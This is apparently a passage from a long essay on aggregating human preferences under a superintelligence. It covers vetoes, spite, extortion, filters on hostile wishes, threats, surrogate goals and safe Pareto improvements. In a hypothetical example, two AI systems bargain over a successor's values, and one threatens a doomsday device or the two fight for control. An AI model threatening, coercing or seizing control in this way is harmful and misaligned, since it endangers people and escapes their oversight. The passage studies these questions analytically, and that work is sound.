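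Telling the truth is the best strategy only for people who care about nothing but their own outcome. If Vera would gain 10 from the clean lake but enjoys her neighbours' losses, she can claim that she would lose 85. The work still goes ahead, she pays nothing, and her claim costs them 45. But if she misjudges their gains and claims too much, she stops the work and has to pay for doing so.

Pivotal payments at least make large acts of spite expensive. If a cure were worth $1,000 to each of 8.2 billion people, a lone hater who blocked it would owe about $8.2 trillion. Nobody has that much, so requiring people to be able to pay before they can refuse would stop the hater, as well as a poor person with a good reason to refuse. Designers could also exclude spite, but they would need a way to recognise it.

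### If a superintelligence already knew everyone's valuation

Each impossibility result depends on people knowing something about themselves that nobody else knows. A superintelligence that could estimate valuations accurately, as the proposals for extrapolating people's wishes assume, would not need their reports. In the factory town, it could pay $100 to each resident whom the smoke would harm and nothing to the others. This would cost $50 per head and leave $30. Goldlücke and Schmitz (2018) make the same point about Rob's model of pollution claims, where full information produces the best outcome as long as payments are unrestricted.

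The estimates would have to be extremely accurate if people could still refuse. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and are typically about $1. If the system offered each person exactly the estimated amount, the offer would be too low for about half of all people. The system would have to add about $6.40 to each offer to have an even chance that all 8.2 billion are high enough. A project with a large surplus could afford this, but not one that would benefit people by only $5 each.

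Knowing everyone's valuations doesn't settle who gets the surplus. Even if everyone knows that Vera loses 5 and her neighbours gain 90, leaving 85 to divide, she can still demand at least 60. *A General Theory of Holdouts* (Yu, 2025) finds that a unanimity rule can solve this if the proposer can commit to cancelling the deal when anyone refuses. Vera then accepts the offer because the alternative is nothing. If she expects a better offer after refusing, she has good reason to wait.

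A superintelligence might be able to make that commitment, but it would have to be prepared to abandon a cure for everybody because one person was stubborn. It would also have great power over the division, since whoever makes a final offer can keep nearly everything or give it to anyone they like. An offer of 5.01 would leave Vera barely better off, and she might sincerely prefer nothing to a split she found insulting. Her valuation would then depend on the division, so the system couldn't treat valuation and division as separate problems.

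People could also change what they want. If the system pays people more for larger losses, someone who knows that lying is useless still has a reason to become more attached to the weeds, or to raise children who are. The system would measure these new preferences correctly and pay for them.

Better information makes no difference to Bob, who would turn down any offer from a superintelligence that spared heretics.

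## Ignoring malicious reasons and refusing to reward threats

No payment will persuade Bob to agree, so a superintelligence can act only by disregarding his refusal. It needs a principle for doing so, because otherwise its designers could disregard anybody. One possible principle is to ignore refusals that come from hatred. That wouldn't stop extortionists, who need not hate anyone. But they refuse only to get paid, so they would have no reason to refuse if the system reliably never paid them.

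### Leaving hatred out

The economist John Harsanyi, in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, built an exclusion of this kind into utilitarianism, even though he held that a person's own wants are the final test of what is good for that person. To allow for mistakes, he counted only "true" preferences, the ones people would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a calm state of mind. This is close to Yudkowsky's extrapolation. But Harsanyi thought some people's true preferences might still be hostile, and he excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice altogether.

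He argued that we owe each other help because of goodwill and sympathy, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige us to help them hurt another. The hater remains a member of the moral community and keeps a say about everything else, but the hostile part of their personality "has no claim for a hearing". The philosopher J. J. C. Smart disagreed. He thought that no pleasure was bad in itself, and that sadism was objectionable only because of the harm sadists do. On that view, the pleasure of enough sadists could outweigh their victim's suffering.

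Under pivotal payments, excluding Vera's resentment would spare her neighbours from paying for the pain their happiness causes her. The mechanism would count only her gain from the clean lake, and nobody would pay anything.

The political theorist Robert Goodin called this "laundering" preferences, which means removing certain wishes before adding up the rest. He contrasted it with rights, which rule out certain decisions whatever people want. Davidad's rule works like a right, since it rules out any action that leaves somebody worse off. But hostile wishes can still cause deadlock, because they help determine who counts as worse off. Goodin also thought that a government insults people by weighing a wish to humiliate them, even if the wish is outweighed.

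He wanted to exclude such wishes for reasons the hater would have to accept. Some people wish they were less hateful, so ignoring their hatred respects what they want. Others might give up meddling in their neighbours' lives if the neighbours did the same. He even argued that sadists implicitly want public policy to respect their victims' dignity, because humiliating a person without dignity would be no more satisfying than kicking a dog. But a sadist could want everyone else to respect the victim and still want an exemption for himself. None of these arguments works on Bob either, because he is proud of his intolerance and would reject a truce with heretics.

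### Wishes about Steve

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg proposes that the AI take someone's wish about Steve into account only if the wish is concern for Steve's wellbeing or Steve would approve of the AI counting it. Everyone else gets the same protection. This rule doesn't need the hater's agreement or a list of vices. Cederborg offered it as a starting point for many possible designs, and thought that giving people this kind of influence was necessary but not sufficient for a safe design.

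In the parliament of delegates, the rule stops the fanatics' delegates from voting for hell, because the wish to punish heretics is about the heretics, who don't approve of it. The heretics then have no reason to accept a lesser punishment to avoid hell. In Yudkowsky's example, the hostile 1% could vote only for their other wishes, and could demand about 1% of the future instead of all of it. The rule also protects the 49% from a majority who think it would be "sort of nice" to hurt them.

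Ignoring malicious reasons helps with vetoes too. Fred's refusal to let Steve have a cure no longer counts. The fanatic who dislikes each heretic's cake as much as he values his own can't veto giving all ten people two cakes each, because his only objection is to other people's cake.

Cederborg's rule handles sincere moral beliefs better than Harsanyi's list does. The fanatics don't think of themselves as malicious. They believe that heretics deserve to suffer, and somebody applying Harsanyi's list would have to decide whether that is malice or a mistaken idea of justice. Cederborg's rule doesn't require that decision, because the heretics disapprove either way.

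The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wanted to exclude even kind wishes about other people, since counting them gives popular people extra influence. If a woman with a thousand friends and a hermit want the same house, counting every kind wish puts 1,001 people on her side and one on his. Cederborg's rule does not solve this problem, but excluding kind wishes would mean ignoring parents who want their children to be happy.

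The rule protects only the people the AI is supposed to serve. It would ignore a wish to create minds and torture them if the purpose was to hurt one of those people, but not if a sadist just wanted to torture the minds. Designers could extend the protection to every mind the AI might create, but they would have to think of it in advance.

### What a wish is about

Suppose Steve has been following Ann, and she wants him kept away from her house. Read literally, the rule would ignore her wish, because it is about Steve, isn't concern for his wellbeing, and doesn't have his approval. The sensible reading is that Ann's wish is about her own safety. But Bob can similarly say that he has no wish about Dave and only wants to live under an ethical ruler.

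One way to tell them apart is to change the other person and keep everything else the same. Ann would want her stalker kept away whoever he was. Bob would drop his objection if Dave held different beliefs, even though nothing in Bob's own life had changed. The same test can separate mixed motives. Suppose the noise from a clinic for Steve would do Fred 3 units of harm, and his hatred of Steve adds another 50. If the clinic were for a stranger, Fred would accept 3 units of compensation, so the system counts 3.

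No court could do this reliably. Israeli judges must rely on testimony alone, and can take years to determine one owner's reasons. A superintelligence might manage it if it could predict what people would want in situations that never happen. But then whose refusals counted would depend on its predictions, and a person it wrongly classified as a hater could not veto that classification.

The test also excludes some motives that many people respect. A widow might want her husband's murderer to stay in prison, although he is now too frail to hurt anyone. She would want him released if he were innocent, so her wish depends on who he is and what he did. It isn't for his benefit, and he objects. People whom a murderer might attack could still ask for protection on their own behalf, but a wish for punishment for its own sake would never count. That may be the right answer, but it takes a side in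 an old moral argument. Bob could object that the test imposes a programmer's private morality on everyone, which was Yudkowsky's objection to a bill of rights.

The exception for concern also causes trouble. An inquisitor may hurt Steve because he sincerely believes that a little pain now will save Steve from eternal pain later. If the belief is false, extrapolation should correct it. But if the inquisitor thinks that wellbeing consists of holiness, there may be no factual mistake to correct. The AI could use Steve's own idea of wellbeing, but then the exception adds little to the requirement that Steve approve.

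People can also pursue a hostile aim through a neutral one. Suppose a movement hates the people of a certain valley. Pretending to care about wildflowers wouldn't fool a system that reads minds, but the movement could raise children who really love the valley's flowers and want nobody to live there. The children would object to any inhabitants, so testing whether their objection depends on who lives there wouldn't reveal the movement's hostility. People can also block each other without any hostility, as Intef and Ahmose do with their incompatible temples. So even a perfect filter for hatred wouldn't guarantee that any permissible action remained.

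A less obvious drawback is that resentment sometimes protects people. Vera might turn down an insulting offer in disgust, so her neighbours have a reason to share more of the gain. If the system ignored refusals that came from resentment or envy, her neighbours could safely offer her barely more than her loss.

With such filters, an individual veto becomes more like a right to object on approved grounds, because a refusal works only if the system accepts the reason. Cederborg's rule instead gives people a veto over the influence of other people's wishes about them. Steve can't use it to block a cure for Fred, but he also can't use it to stop a town from flooding his house for a reservoir if the townspeople have never heard of him. The rule protects people from persecution but not from being in the way, which was the danger Susette Kelo and Wilhelmina Dery faced.

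### Never paying

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described a threat as a declaration that, if the other person doesn't comply, you will do something you would rather not do. Because carrying out a threat hurts the person who made it, making one is worthwhile only if the victim is fairly likely to give in. Victims can therefore protect themselves by making it impossible to give in, but they have to do this before the threat is made and let the other side know, since a secret commitment doesn't deter anyone.

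Suppose Vera demands an amount D, carrying out her threat would cost her c, and there is a chance q that her neighbours pay. On average, the threat earns her

qD − (1 − q)c,

so it is worth making if q is greater than c/(D + c).

If she is a strategic holdout who would gain 10 from a clean lake, she loses 10 by blocking the work. If she demands 60, she needs at least a 10/70 chance of payment, or about 14%, for refusing to be worthwhile. Her neighbours therefore only have to convince her that they probably won't pay. If she is an extortionist who doesn't care about the lake, she loses nothing by refusing, so any chance of payment makes it worthwhile. A small charge for refusing would help a little. With a charge of 1, she would need a chance of about 1.6%.

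If she is malicious and blocking the work is worth 20 to her, c is −20, and she gains from blocking it even if she is certain that nobody will pay. A policy of never paying therefore saves her neighbours money but doesn't stop her from blocking the work on their lake.

The policy is hard to stick to because breaking it will sometimes look sensible. Once Vera has refused, her neighbours can pay 60 for something worth 90 to them, so they gain from refusing to pay only if it discourages later threats. Designers could solve part of this by building a superintelligence that was unable to pay, but they would also have to deal with private payments. If one person were blocking a cure for cancer, a dying billionaire would gladly pay them to stop, and everybody else would learn that they could get rich by using their vetoes.

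Vera can also commit herself by setting her veto to refuse automatically unless she receives 60, then going somewhere nobody can reach her. If she does this before her neighbours adopt their policy, they must choose between gaining 30 and gaining nothing. If each side commits without knowing what the other has done, the weeds stay and nobody gains anything.

### Which refusals are threats

The angler also says she will refuse unless somebody pays her. A policy of ignoring all such demands would deny her the compensation that makes a veto fair.

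One test is to ask what each person would do if payment were impossible. The angler would still refuse, so her demand for 6 reflects a real loss. The holdout would sign, because she wants the clean lake. The extortionist would have no reason to make a threat. A system that could predict these choices would compensate the angler and pay the other two nothing for their consent. But the malicious Vera would also refuse if payment were impossible, so the system could distinguish her from the angler only by her reasons.

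The answer also depends on the baseline. Suppose someone builds a smoky factory beside a village just so that the villagers will pay him to close it. Once the factory is running, it makes a profit, so he would keep it open even if nobody could pay him to close it. Judged from today, he is an ordinary owner who wants compensation for a real loss, but judged from the day before he built the factory, he is an extortionist. To detect the extortion, the system has to work out what he would have done on that earlier day if he had known that nobody could pay him.

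Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, gives a similar case. A different Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals, and Alice doesn't. She threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over resources. Whether or not he complies, he will probably think the world is worse than if she had never existed. If Alice were already a farmer and Bob paid her to treat her animals better, it would be an ordinary trade that left both better off. The payment and the treatment of the animals might be the same in the two cases. The difference is whether Alice would have mistreated the animals if Bob hadn't cared.

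### What threats could do to moral trade

Moorhouse and MacAskill are otherwise fairly hopeful about bargaining between people with different values. Suppose most people want a pleasant, recognisably human future, and a minority wants as much happiness as possible. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took all the other galaxies within reach, both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. Superintelligent advisers could find many more bargains like this and enforce contracts between people who don't trust each other.

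Threats could destroy most of those gains. If 1% of all resources are used to carry out threats, and they do 100 times as much harm as they could otherwise have done good, the harm slightly outweighs the good done with the other 99%, as with the hostile 1% in Yudkowsky's parliament. But someone could create a hell without wanting one, because they had threatened to and their victim refused to give in. Even if victims always gave in, people too scrupulous to make threats might gradually lose their resources to people who make them.

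The natural remedy is a law against threats, which a superintelligence could presumably enforce. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt, with good reason, that everybody would agree to such a law or that it would last. People who expected to profit from threats would want compensation for giving them up, and under a unanimity rule they could veto the ban. The law would also have to define a threat, which means choosing a baseline, and each person would favour the one that made their own demands look like fair trades, just as Russia and Prussia would have rejected any definition that made bribing a Polish deputy an offence.

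Forethought still recommends trying hard to prevent threats, even if this requires considerable sacrifices. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't studied the subject in depth. Little public writing on it exists, partly because drawing attention to threats could encourage people to make them.

### Threats that do no damage when they fail

Even if threats can't be eliminated, it may be possible to make them less destructive. One way is a surrogate goal, which the researcher Tobias Baumann proposed for AI systems. The potential victim starts to care about something harmless in addition to what it really values, so that a threatener will target the harmless thing instead.

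Suppose an AI agent bargains for Vera's nine neighbours, and they design it to treat Vera burning 9 of her own money as just as bad as losing the lake work. If she threatens, "Pay me 60 or I'll burn 9," the agent gives in exactly as often as it would to a threat to block the work. If it refuses, she burns her money, the work goes ahead, and her neighbours keep their gain of 90. She ends up with 10 − 9 = 1 instead of the 0 she would have got by blocking the work, so she has a slight reason to choose the harmless threat, but hardly any more reason than before to make a threat at all. The burning has to cost her nearly as much as blocking would, because she would be tempted to make more threats if carrying them out cost her nothing.

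This is an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how people or AI systems bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever strategies they started with. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022. It doesn't require the bargainers to agree on what would be fair. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing catastrophic conflict between AI systems, gives another example in its 2026 research agenda. Two AIs are bargaining over whose values a more powerful successor should have. One demands half of the influence. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. They could keep those demands but agree that, if the demands conflict, they will fight for control without the device, which both would prefer to destruction.

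It works only if making failure less harmful doesn't change what each side demands. Someone who knows that failure will be harmless may ask for more or concede less. If the neighbours' agent secretly stopped caring about burnt money, Vera would go back to threatening the lake. So each side must be able to check that the other is bargaining exactly as hard as before. They may also disagree about which less harmful outcome to use.

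In 2024, Anthony DiGiovanni and colleagues worked out when each side would choose such an arrangement for its own benefit. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton explain the result in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*. Under certain conditions, each side is sure to do at least as well as it would in the efficient deal it likes least, which is usually the one that gives the other side everything it wants. So if both sides would rather surrender than face annihilation, they will avoid it. The main conditions are that the two sides commit at the same time, that each can verify the other's commitment (perhaps by reading its source code), and that neither expects the other to bargain harder in response.

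That guarantee is valuable when conflict is worse than surrender, but with an ordinary veto the two can be equally bad. If Vera blocks the lake work, her neighbours are left with the weeds. If they surrender and pay her their whole gain of 90, they are no better off than with the weeds. The guarantee therefore gives them nothing they don't already have. It would help against someone who could make the world much worse than the baseline, as in the parliament with a random draw.

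Safe Pareto improvements don't help against a malicious veto-holder either. Such a person wants to cause real damage, and watching a neighbour's agent get upset about burnt money would not satisfy them. For the same reason, a fanatic would not accept a simulated hell with nobody in it.

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that early mistakes could prevent this. For example, developers might take the sensible precaution of forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed all the humans, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The group plans to test whether current models endorse rash commitments, to persuade AI companies to preserve the option of using safe Pareto improvements, and to prepare for AI systems to take over some of the research. So far, it has found models mostly poor at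 reasoning about the subject.

### Manufactured refusals

People might learn to hate if hatred gave them power, just as they might grow more attached to weeds if a system rewarded attachment. In Yudkowsky's parliament, where crueller wishes earn a larger share, a movement of a million selfish people could demand about 0.012% of the future. If it taught its members to want a hell 100 times as bad as heaven is good, it could demand 101 times as much, or about 1.2%. The members would have to sincerely want this hell, but parents and governments have often taught people to hate.

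Rewarding sincere threats but not bluffs makes this worse, because if the system can detect bluffs, an extortionist does best to become someone who would carry out the threat. Refusing to reward sincere haters won't change their minds, but it gives other people no reason to become like them.

It may also become possible to create new voters. In one old objection to CEV, a villain uploads his mind and makes a trillion slightly different copies before the system counts everybody's wishes. The rest of humanity would then have less than 1% of the weight. The system could treat similar minds as one, but then ordinary people who agree with each other would also lose influence.

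Under a unanimity rule, he wouldn't need a trillion copies, since one new mind with the right obsession could block everything. A hater who already has a veto would gain nothing from this, but an ordinary person who wanted a refusal he could sell would. He might have no objection to a cure himself, so his own refusal would fail any test of what he would do without payment. But he could create a mind that sincerely hated the cure, then offer to make it stop objecting for a fee. If the system compensated each new mind for its suffering, he could create a million of them and claim compensation for each.

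The obvious defence is to fix the list of veto-holders, and what they want, as of an early date, so that nobody can gain by adopting extreme values or making copies afterwards. Designers would have to choose a date that had already passed when they announced it, or people would rush to qualify, as landowners near Orlando raised their prices once they heard about Disney. Even a past date may be too late if people had already guessed by then that such a system was coming.

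No date is neutral, either. Any population includes groups that grew through conquest or large families, so choosing the year 2000 rewards growth before then. People born later would have no veto, and at about 130 million births a year, they would number more than a billion within a decade. The living would be held to their old preferences. Someone who left a hateful sect in 2030 would still have a fanatic's veto, and someone who fell in love that year could not use a veto to protect the resulting marriage. Yudkowsky's worry about letting the past veto the future would apply to each person's own past.

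A narrower freeze would do less damage. The system could let everyone, including newcomers, veto what it does to them, and let their wishes about their own lives change freely. It would ignore only new objections to benefits for other people. A child raised by a sect to hate would then be as safe from harm as any other child, but the sect would gain no extra power to block benefits to others. The valley's children would be a harder case, because they have done nothing wrong and would lose something they truly love.
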